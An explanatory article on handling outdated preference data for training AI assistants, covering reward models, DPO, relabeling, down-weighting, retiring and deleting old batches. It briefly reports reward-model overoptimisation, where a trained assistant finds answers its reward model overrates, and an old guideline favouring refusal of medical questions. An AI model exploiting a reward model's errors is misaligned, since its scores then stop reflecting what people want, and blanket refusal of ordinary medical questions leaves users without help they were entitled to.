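# What to do with old preference data: updating, down-weighting, relabeling and retiring it

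## Preference data and the ways it goes out of date

Preference data are records of people's choices between two answers from an AI system. Companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these choices and train the assistants on them so that later answers resemble the ones people picked. This happens in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on general text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Preferences matter most for things a program can't check, such as tone, how much detail to give, and when to decline a request.

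When a company has collected preference data for a few years, its oldest records may reflect rating instructions it has since rewritten, compare answers from models it no longer uses, and come from raters who left long ago. But the company paid for all of these records, and standard training methods treat a choice from 2023 the same as one from last week.

### From a pair to a trained assistant

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a rater preferred. Raters are often contract workers who follow a guideline, a set of written rules for what makes one answer better than another. Their choice is only relative, and Lambert stresses that the preferred answer is often not correct. It may be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other.

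The older way to train on pairs goes through a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same result, and equal scores give 0.5.

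Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the labels in the archive as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chose A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chose B. The size of the correction is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. A label for B, which contradicts the current scores, therefore produces a correction almost three times as large as a label for A. The correction is the same size whether the contradicting label corrects an error or follows a guideline that has since been abandoned.

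Once the reward model is fitted, it takes the raters' place and scores the assistant's answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. In their method, DPO, the assistant's own probabilities play the part of the scores. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

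$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. The symbol $p$ stands for the probability that the assistant in training gives to an answer when it sees the prompt, $q$ for the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the assistant as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ for a number that sets how tightly the training holds the assistant to that reference. In words: for each answer, compare how likely the assistant is to write it now with how likely it was at the start. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. At the start both ratios are 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a rater picks the preferred answer. With $\beta$ at 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one brings the figure to 0.8.

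DPO trains directly on the stored answers, so it teaches today's assistant to imitate a preferred answer that a weak model wrote three years ago. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that produced the pairs as the reference or, if that model is unavailable, first training the reference on the preferred answers. No single reference fits an archive whose answers come from a succession of models.

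Both methods assume that all the labels reflect one unchanging set of preferences, and neither formula includes the date a label was collected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the training signal stays as it was on the day of collection. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) write that when preferences shift during collection, the shift enters training as label noise, as though the raters had made mistakes.

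### Why the data arrive in batches

A batch is the pairs a company collects in one period under one set of conditions. Companies collect data in batches partly for commercial reasons. Many buy their labels from vendors, and Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks go mostly to calibration, and buyers can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches. Small rounds also lower the risk, since a team can see whether training is on track before all the data arrive. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, counted six rounds of preference data for Meta's Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron.

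Preference data goes out of date mainly for a technical reason. As an assistant improves, its answers change, and a reward model fitted to the older answers becomes unreliable on the newer ones. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives this as the reason for collecting new preference pairs from the latest model before each new round of tuning. Meta collected 14 weekly batches this way, from 5,561 pairs in the first to 249,356 in the last.

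Updating preference data takes weeks at a time but can go on for years, because the cycle starts again with every new model and every new guideline. In the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that a developer will normally retrain its assistant from time to time to match an updated specification. They warn that human safety data can go out of date as guidelines change, and that fixing it often means relabeling old data or collecting new data, both of which are slow and expensive.

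### Label change and input change

Preference data can go out of date in two ways. Label change means the same pair would get a different label today. Input change means the prompts or answers that now need judging differ from those in the old pairs, whether or not any label would change. Statisticians call these concept drift and covariate shift, respectively. Label change has four main sources and input change has two.

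The most obvious source of label change is a new guideline. Mu and colleagues sort requests by the response the guideline calls for: a brief flat refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's state of mind, or compliance. If a new guideline moves one kind of request from refusal to compliance, the old labels for those requests are wrong wherever a refusal was compared with a helpful answer. New guidelines also tend to come out before anyone can collect good data on them. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes this problem for safety rules that change continuously.

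Labels can also change because different people give them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that affect human judgments. In an OpenAI experiment by Mu and colleagues, some raters judging answers to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help a user in another country. Raters recruited elsewhere might well have chosen differently under the same guideline, even on the same day.

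The same rater, working under the same rules, may also get tired, find shortcuts or grow stricter over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Meta noticed that its raters worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task, but efficiency figures can't show whether they also judged differently.

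Finally, the world changes, and so does what people want from an assistant. Son and colleagues mention new information, a different mix of people answering, and social influence as reasons. For example, a label favoring an answer that recommends a certain medicine may have been right until a regulator withdrew the drug. Tastes also change without any such event. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tests how stable people's answers are by asking the same people the same moral questions in repeated sessions.

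Input change comes mainly from newer models. In Meta's batches, the average answer grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first week to 259 in the fourteenth. The share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose sharply, since both answers now came from good models. Raters agree less often on close pairs than on clear ones, so a rise in disagreement from batch to batch does not by itself show that raters' standards have changed.

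Prompts also change, sometimes on purpose. Meta asked its raters to start with fairly simple prompts and work up to complex ones. Users also change what they ask. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, from December 2022 to February 2026. Conversations in which users mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or hand over a task, made up only a few percent of the total at first, but about a fifth or more in all four countries by the end. The participants were paid online workers who volunteered their histories, so the exact share may not hold for other users.

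*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing tasks made up 53.7% of conversations in November 2023, and that use later broadened towards conversational, reflective and personal topics. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that individual users bring a wider range of topics over time, and ask more questions about health and mental health. A preference archive from 2023 may therefore contain thousands of sound judgments on cover letters but very few on how to answer someone who is grieving.

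A preference label can go out of date while the prompt and answers remain useful. In an invented example, the prompt asks whether to take a double dose of blood pressure tablets after missing one. Answer A declines to discuss medication and recommends a doctor. Answer B explains that doubling up is generally unsafe, says what to check in the leaflet, and suggests calling a pharmacist. The guideline at the time told raters to prefer refusals on medical questions, so the label favours A. Under a guideline that asks for careful help, the label should favour B. People still ask this question and the two answers are still worth comparing, so the pair can be kept with its label reversed. Training on the old label would make the assistant worse by the current standard.

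In the second pair, the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A gives a short, correct account of how air scatters sunlight, and answer B claims that the sky reflects the sea. The label favours A, and any rater today would agree. But the current assistant doesn't make B's mistake. It writes two correct explanations, one a little longer and one a little warmer, and the old pair barely helps the reward model choose between them. Relabeling the old pair would cost money and produce the same label. In this case, the archive lacks pairs made from current answers.

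Outdated labels and new kinds of questions can both make a reward model predict new labels badly. Some events cause both problems, such as a drug withdrawal, which makes an old label wrong and also prompts users to ask questions that nobody asked before.

### The available remedies

Retirement removes old pairs from training, and the company may then archive them, keep them as a test set or delete them. Meta did this for the DPO step of Llama 3's training, which used only the latest batches (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Relabeling by people has current raters judge old pairs again under the current guideline. Relabeling by a model has a language model judge them using written rules, as in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), where the researchers replaced the human labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset. Down-weighting, the method of Son and colleagues,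 keeps every pair but multiplies its weight by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each time step of age. Continual training updates an existing model on new pairs and preserves what it learned before by adding a penalty or mixing in some old pairs. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes this approach in general form.

### An invented archive

Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. The calculations below therefore use an archive whose figures are all invented. It holds 100,000 pairs in four batches, with one label per pair.

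| | Batch 1 (oldest) | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| General questions (85%) | 34,000 | 25,500 | 17,000 | 8,500 |
| Medical questions (10%) | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety tests (5%) | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Guideline on medical questions | refuse | careful help | careful help | careful help |
| Company supplying the raters | first | first | second | second |
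| Source of the answers | earlier models | earlier models | earlier models | current model |

The dataset's size follows an old rule of thumb of 100,000 preferences, which Interconnects already treated as dated in 2024; Meta had 1.4 million pairs for Llama 2. Its batches deliberately shrink over time, unlike Meta's, which grew. This makes the dataset awkward, because the oldest conditions account for the most data.

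The changes overlap. The 4,000 medical pairs in batch 1 follow a guideline that no longer applies, so label change is almost certain wherever a refusal was compared with a helpful answer. The first company's raters labelled 70,000 pairs, some of which the second company's raters might have judged differently. Because each pair has only one label, nobody can tell from the archive how many, or how often two raters from the same period would have disagreed. Input change affects the 90,000 pairs whose answers come from earlier models. Only batch 4 fully matches present conditions, and it contains just 1,000 medical pairs and 500 safety tests.

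The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to estimate what happens if a company trains on all of this data unchanged. Suppose that every medical pair sets a refusal against careful help, that raters always followed the guideline in force, and that the pairs are otherwise alike, so the reward model cannot tell one batch from another. Under these assumptions, raters chose the refusal 4,000 times and careful help 6,000 times. The best fit scores careful help ln(6,000/4,000), or 0.41 points, higher than the refusal, which predicts that raters will prefer careful help 60% of the time. Raters following the current guideline would prefer it every time.

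## Measuring what has changed in an old archive

The 60% figure rests on assumptions, which a company can replace with measurements by having current raters relabel a sample of the old pairs. But a new label that differs from the old one doesn't prove that anything changed, since two raters working on the same day under the same guideline also sometimes disagree. The company therefore also has to measure this baseline disagreement and work out how much of the difference between old and new labels it explains.

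### Recording where each label came from

Every label needs a record of its date, the group of raters, the version of the guideline, and the model that wrote the answers. Without these facts, the company in the invented archive example couldn't see that batch 1's medical labels follow a refusal rule, or that the raters' employer changed between batches 2 and 3. An anonymous code for each rater is also worth storing, because it lets the company compare the same rater's labels from different days.

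Many datasets lack some of the records needed to measure what has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets open to researchers hold the prompts, answers and label, and often a timestamp, but that rater codes are unreliable and records of a rater's earlier work are usually missing. Academic papers have similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently gave the recruitment method, the raters' expertise and the number of labels, but often left out how the raters were taught the task, who settled disagreements, and how far the raters agreed. The missing agreement figures are the most serious loss for an old archive, because nobody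 can recover them later.

A company may be able to work out which version of the guideline some of its old labels were made under. Vendor invoices show when labels were delivered, and saved copies of the guideline show which rules applied on each date. If labels made under two versions are still mixed, relabeling measures only the average change across both.

### Relabeling a sample blind

The company should sample each stratum separately. If it drew 1,500 pairs at random from all of batch 1, only about 75 would be safety tests, too few for a usable estimate. Drawing 500 pairs from each of the three strata costs the same and gives a usable estimate for each.

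Labels can change much more in some parts of an archive than in others. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) relabeled texts by the likely attributes of the speaker, such as gender or age, under a refined guideline. It compared old and new labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For "male" and "female", kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The study used texts that were already in dispute, which exaggerates the change, but an average over the four languages would have hidden where it happened. A multilingual archive may need strata by language as well as by subject.

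Two current raters then label each sampled pair separately, following the current guideline. They should not see the old label, because they would drift towards it and the company would underestimate the change. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites an earlier experiment in which people marked the part of speech of each word in a text. Agreement was 92.8% when they started from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output, because the output pulled them towards the same answer.

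Asking raters to confirm a choice is even less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. The software should also shuffle which answer appears first and mix the old pairs with recent ones, so raters don't treat the sample as a special task.

Even a careful blind repeat won't reproduce every label. For *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted the same news texts by topic twice, using the same instructions and without seeing the earlier labels. The two rounds agreed at about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Choosing between two good answers leaves more room for doubt than choosing a news topic.

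### From disagreement to reversed preferences

Call the label that most raters would give a pair its majority label, and suppose each rater departs from it with probability *e*. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them departs, so the baseline disagreement *s* is

$$s = 2e(1-e), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2s}}{2}$$

If two current raters disagree on 25% of pairs, *e* is 14.6%. This means that even among new labels, about one in seven differs from the answer most raters would choose. A reward model that always predicted the majority label would therefore match only 85.4% of single labels.

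Now let *f* be the share of pairs whose majority label has reversed since the old label was collected. On an unchanged pair, the old and new labels disagree at the baseline rate *s*. On a reversed pair they disagree at the rate 1 − *s*, because the only way for them to match is for exactly one rater to depart from the majority of their own time. The total rate of disagreement between old and new labels, *D*, combines the two kinds of pair:

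$$D = (1-f)\,s + f\,(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{D-s}{1-2s}$$

Suppose the company samples 500 pairs from each stratum of batch 1, and the two current raters disagree with each other on 25% of pairs in every stratum. *D* is the average rate at which their labels differ from the old ones.

| Stratum of batch 1 | Pairs | Old and new labels disagree (*D*) | Current raters disagree (*s*) | Estimated share reversed (*f*) | 95% interval for *f* |
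|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34,000 | 26% | 25% | 2% | −6% to 10% |
| Medical | 4,000 | 47% | 25% | 44% | 36% to 52% |
| Safety | 2,000 | 25% | 25% | 0% | −8% to 8% |

In the general and safety strata, *D* is about a quarter, but almost all of that disagreement is baseline and doesn't show that the labels have gone out of date. In the medical stratum, though, about 1,760 of the 4,000 preferences have reversed. That is fewer than assumed in the earlier calculation, presumably because many medical pairs compared two refusals or two real answers. Whether the current majority should overrule the old one is a separate question.

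The estimate gives the share of pairs that have reversed but doesn't identify which ones. In the general stratum, only about 6% of the pairs with conflicting labels have really reversed, and the rest conflict because of rater error. In the medical stratum, 70% have reversed. If a company replaced every general label with a single new one, most of the changes would come from errors in the old or new labels.

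The intervals are wide because the formula magnifies sampling error. A rate of 25% measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 points. The formula takes the difference between two such rates, *D* and *s*, whose errors partly cancel because they come from the same pairs. It then divides by 0.5, which doubles the remaining error. The standard error of *f* is √(0.75 / 500), or 3.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about 7.6 points either way.

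So the 2% in the general stratum can't be distinguished from zero. To distinguish them, the company would need about 7,200 general pairs and 14,400 new labels. The safety result is also uncertain, since 0% measured on 500 pairs is compatible with 8% of safety preferences having reversed. That uncertainty matters if the company would act differently at 8%.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting agreement figures with confidence intervals. For designs more complicated than this one, a computer can bootstrap the intervals by drawing 500 pairs from the sample at random, allowing repeats, recalculating *f*, and doing this thousands of times. Each draw has to take whole pairs with all their labels to preserve the link between *D* and *s*.

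### What the formula assumes

The baseline has to be measured on the same pairs as *D*. Suppose the company measured it on batch 4, where both answers come from a better model and are harder to tell apart, and found 35%. The formula would give −30% for the general stratum, which is impossible.

The formula also assumes that the old raters were as careful as the current ones. If the old raters disagreed with the majority 20% of the time and current raters do so 14.6% of the time, *D* would be 28.8% with no reversals, and the formula would give a reversal rate of 8%. Nobody can check this assumption if each old pair has only one label. A company can avoid this problem in future archives by collecting second labels on a few percent of each new batch.

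Reversed pairs may also be easier or harder to judge than the rest. In the medical stratum, raters probably disagree much less than 25% of the time when a guideline directly settles whether to refuse. If they disagree on only 5% of the reversed pairs, a larger fraction of those pairs counts toward *D* than the formula assumes, and the share reversed is 24%, not 44%. The lowest share that fits the measurements is the difference *D* − *s*, which is 22% here. The company can narrow the range by splitting the stratum into pairs that set a refusal against an answer and pairs that don't, and measuring *s* and *D* for each.

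Raters' errors also have to be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may shift their judgments in the same direction. If this happened to today's raters, they would agree with each other and disagree with the old labels, and the formula would count their shared bias as a change in preferences. The paper proposes a test for the effect but doesn't measure it. Most public evidence of strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation rather than preference ranking. An inexpensive precaution is to spread the relabeling over several weeks and more than one team.

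The hardest assumption to defend is that each pair has one majority label and that everyone who chose otherwise made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several raters per pair. Setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the answers' length or complexity, or a prompt with several reasonable readings, so many raters were expressing a taste rather than making a mistake.

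The formula fails on questions of taste when raters are nearly evenly split. Suppose 55% of raters preferred the longer of two answers three years ago and 45% do now. Two current raters would disagree 49.5% of the time, and an old and a new label would disagree 50.5% of the time, so *f* is 100%. The majority has reversed, but as few as ten raters in a hundred may have changed their minds. The denominator is also only 0.01, so even a small sampling error would change the result greatly. The company should collect several labels for each such pair and report how the split moved.

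The company can test this assumption by giving some raters the same pair twice. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes by raters who shared the same view, a rater would contradict their own earlier label as often as a colleague's. If raters contradict themselves on 10% of pairs and each other on 25%, much of the baseline disagreement comes from stable differences in taste.

### How often people contradict themselves

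In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues describe the largest test of this kind considered here. Participants saw pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six scenarios came back twice in every session, and the software shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

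For each repeated scenario, the researchers measured how often a participant departed from their own more common answer. The average rate was between 6% and 20%. It was lowest for scenarios in which seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and higher when the features conflicted more. Participants who weighed more features and took longer to choose were also less stable.

These percentages correspond to *e* in the formula, and the 14.6% in the invented archive falls within their range. If the departures were independent, two answers from the same person would differ roughly 11% to 32% of the time. The departures all occurred within about two weeks, with no new guideline and no change of raters.

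The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, giving a weight to each feature. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions matched, corrected for chance. The match got worse as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Models fitted to 60 noisy choices would differ somewhat even if the person never changed, so the only evidence of real change is this small decline over time.

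Splitting the participants at the median on answer stability and model stability gave four groups. The 147 people with stable answers and stable models relied more and more on the single feature they cared about most, as did the 49 with stable answers but less stable models. Another 55 gave unstable answers but kept weighing many features in much the same way from session to session. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures and changed their feature weights substantially.

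The researchers note that relying on one feature could be a sign of fatigue or of a view becoming clearer, and that choices alone can't show which. A company relabeling old pairs could ask raters for a one-line reason on some of them, which would at least separate choices made because the guideline changed from choices made because one response reads better.

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to train a separate neural network on each participant's choices, then tested it on choices they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. The older language model GPT-2, trained on everyone's choices together, had a gap of only 5 points but did worse than the individual networks for every group. Some gap is inevitable because no model can reliably predict choices made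 at random.

A more informative test was to train a network on one session and test it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, the network's errors on the least stable group rose with the number of choices between training and test. The study lasted days and laypeople were making hypothetical decisions, so it can't show how much a paid rater's judgments change over three years.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels record no preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where one person gave identical answers from the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the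 same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. In 25, the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In 14, people seemed to form a judgment on the spot, based on what struck them at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and later 54. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The sorting relied on the researchers' own judgment. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common empty labels are.

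Estimates of how often the same person scores near-identical prompts differently vary with the method. In PRISM, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 such pairs in the main analysis, but in 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check that drew on a wider pool.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, according to the paper. Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. If this pattern holds generally, baseline disagreement is not neutral noise, and a company that drops its least consistent raters also makes its standard stricter.

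But the measure behind this result can penalize raters for separating mild prompts from severe ones. It counts a rater as inconsistent when their scores vary widely among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of their other scores. A rater who gives every prompt about weapons 100 therefore looks perfectly consistent. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the inconsistent half also changed it on 11, so part of the effect comes from picking different people. The researchers didn't test whether filtering raters improves a reward model.

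Their practical advice is more reliable. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, in a later session where possible or otherwise after at least 20 other items. They estimate that this adds 500 labels to a job of 10,000, or $250 at 50 cents a label. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate of how often a single rater contradicts themselves is rough, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points if the true rate is a quarter. The pooled estimate for all raters is still useful. Repeats can't detect a rater who misreads the guideline the same way every time.

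### Separating the causes

The 44% in the medical stratum could come from the new guideline, from different raters, or from a change in what people want. To isolate the guideline's effect, current raters label the same pairs under the old guideline and then the new one. Suppose their labels under the old guideline disagree with the archive on 27% of medical pairs. The formula gives 4%, which is within sampling error of zero. Since the same raters get 44% under the new guideline, almost all the change comes from the guideline.

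Raters who label the same pairs twice may also change their labels because of practice. *LazyReview* (2025), a study of labeling poor reasoning in reviews of scientific papers, shows a way to check for this. Its annotators labeled the same review passages under successive versions of the guideline, and then a new group that had not helped write any version labeled them too. If the newcomers' labels match the first group's, the change came from the guideline rather than from practice.

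*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measures the effect of practice directly by having annotators label the same texts before and after the main task. A company can also split its raters randomly in half and give each half one of the two guidelines. This avoids the practice effect but requires more labels. It suits raters who already know the new rules and can't easily forget them.

To test whether different raters account for a change in the labels, both labeling companies can judge the same pairs today under the same guideline. In the invented archive, any difference between the companies' judgments would also matter when comparing batches 2 and 3, which share a guideline and contain answers from earlier models but come from different companies. If the first company no longer has its original raters, this test can't fully separate the company's effect from the effect of time.

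Training a reward model on one batch and testing it on another is a cheaper check because it needs no new labels. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch it collected for Llama 2, which made such tests possible. If a model trained on batch 1 predicts held-out labels well for batch 1 but badly for batch 4, the batches differ in some way. The test can't show whether the labels changed, the subjects changed, or the answers became harder to compare.

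Meta's weekly batches illustrate the last of these, with a growing share of nearly equal pairs. Raters marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta attributed the drop in "significantly better" ratings to the improving assistant, though the drop alone might suggest that raters had become careless or indecisive.

This shift alone can lower a reward model's accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness data, the reward model picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time when raters had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called it negligibly better, which is barely above chance. Suppose that in an early batch, raters call the preferred answer significantly better in 40% of pairs, better in 30%, slightly better in 20% and negligibly better in 10%. With Meta's accuracy for each rating, the model would be right about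 70% of the time. If a later batch had the reverse proportions, the figure would fall to 62%, even if every rater applied the same standard to both batches.

To tell the two explanations apart, today's raters can judge a blind sample from both batches. If they also find the later pairs closer, the answers changed.

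## Dropping old batches from training

Relabeling a sample of the invented archive suggested that about 44% of the medical preferences in batch 1 have reversed. The quickest response is to stop training on batch 1. This needs no new labels, but it discards 36,000 pairs on other subjects whose preferences show no clear sign of change. How much this loss matters depends on how the company trains its assistant and how much the old data still influences models it has already built.

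### Excluding, keeping for tests, and deleting

Excluding a batch means taking it off the list of data that a training run reads. If every pair is labeled with its batch number, an engineer can do this in minutes and undo it just as fast. The main danger is that an older mixed dataset may contain the same pairs under another name, so the model still trains on them without anyone noticing.

Keeping a batch as a test set takes more work. Someone has to check its labels against the current guideline, and the models it tests must never have trained on it. Test data often ends up in training data anyway. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, which found that up to 14.4% of the test examples for some language tasks appeared word for word in the training data. A batch that has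 been in use for two years can therefore test only models that were never trained on it at any stage. The company can also repair a test set instead of withdrawing it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) describes options ranging from complete withdrawal to updating, which keeps the valid parts and corrects labeling errors or outdated task definitions.

Deleting a batch means finding every copy, including backups, files prepared for past training runs, and whatever the labeling vendor kept. Luccioni and colleagues followed six public image and video datasets after their owners changed or withdrew them. Microsoft took down one of these, a collection of face photographs called MS-Celeb-1M, in April 2019. Within two months someone had uploaded it to a file-sharing site, and researchers went on to use it in hundreds of papers. Private data should be less likely to leak, but few companies could list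 everywhere a three-year-old batch is stored.

Deletion also destroys evidence. Without the old pairs, nobody can repeat the measurement of reversed labels or find out why an earlier assistant refused medical questions. For this reason, Luccioni and colleagues recommend keeping withdrawn data under restricted access where possible, along with a written report. The report gives the reasons for withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out (including which derived datasets it affects), a way to appeal, a timeline, and rules for using the restricted copy. They also want conferences to check that new papers don't rely on withdrawn data. A company's nearest equivalent is training software that stops any run whose data list includes a retired batch.

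### When a company has to delete

A company's obligation to delete a preference pair comes from how it obtained the data, not from the label being outdated. Prompts are likely to cause trouble because users write about themselves in them.

Withdrawing consent may affect only future training. In its help article *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic tells users of its consumer products that if they switch off training, it will stop using their stored chats in future runs, but their data will remain in models already trained and in training already under way. Deleting a single conversation also keeps it out of future training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. For users who allow training, the company keeps data for five years, including their feedback on answers. According to *Opt-out required*, by the German technology site heise, the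 reasoning is that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data over longer periods should make their behaviour more stable. But many users will change their minds over five years, so a company that trains on user feedback needs to be able to remove single pairs as well as whole batches.

The European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on personal data in AI models in 2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority. In *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), the law firm Fox Rothschild explained that an authority can fine the developer, order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or order it to erase the model. The choice depends on the facts and on what is proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain.

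The United States has a precedent for requiring a company to delete models. The photo app company Ever used its customers' pictures to train facial recognition systems without properly telling them. Luccioni and colleagues recount that its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. If a company hasn't recorded which batches went into which models, it may have to delete far more than such an order covers in order to comply.

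### What old pairs are worth when the standard stays the same

Most decisions to drop a batch involve no legal claim, so the company has to weigh what the old pairs still contribute. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this in a simulation of a company that collects preferences in rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In each of four rounds, the latest version of a 410-million-parameter assistant wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. A fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices and used it to train the assistant for the next round.

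The researchers compared three ways of choosing the small reward model's training data: the latest batch only, all batches so far, or an equal sample from every batch, totaling the size of one batch. In the fourth round, these settings used 1,000 pairs, 4,000 pairs, and 1,000 pairs with about 250 from each round. The assistant restarted from the same checkpoint every time. The researchers ran the latest-batch setting with four random seeds and the other two with eight.

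To see whether the assistant had really improved, they used the 7-billion-parameter model to score its answers to 2,000 unused prompts. They plotted the score against the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the assistant from its starting checkpoint. It is the average, over the assistant's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and its unit is the nat. If every answer has 100 tokens and each token has become 1.65 times as likely, the divergence is about 50 nats.

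After one round, the score fell below zero once the assistant had moved more than about 200 nats, because it had found answers that the small reward model overrated. This failure is known as overoptimisation. By the fourth round, all three ways of choosing the data prevented this drop. Training on all batches gave the highest scores, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats, and the equal sample did slightly better than the latest batch alone. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

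Training on all batches also meant training on four times as many pairs, and Wolf and colleagues connect its success to earlier findings that more data reduces overoptimisation. The equal sample kept the number of pairs fixed, and replacing three quarters of the newest pairs with older ones made the reward model slightly better, if anything. So while the standard stays the same, an old pair is about as useful as a new one, and dropping a batch harms the reward model roughly as much as losing that many pairs of any age.

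But the same model supplied every label, so the labeling standard could not change. The experiment therefore tests only changes in the inputs and does not show whether a company should keep labels that today's raters would reverse. The models were also tiny, and going from 1,000 pairs to 4,000 probably helps more than going from 60,000 to 100,000.

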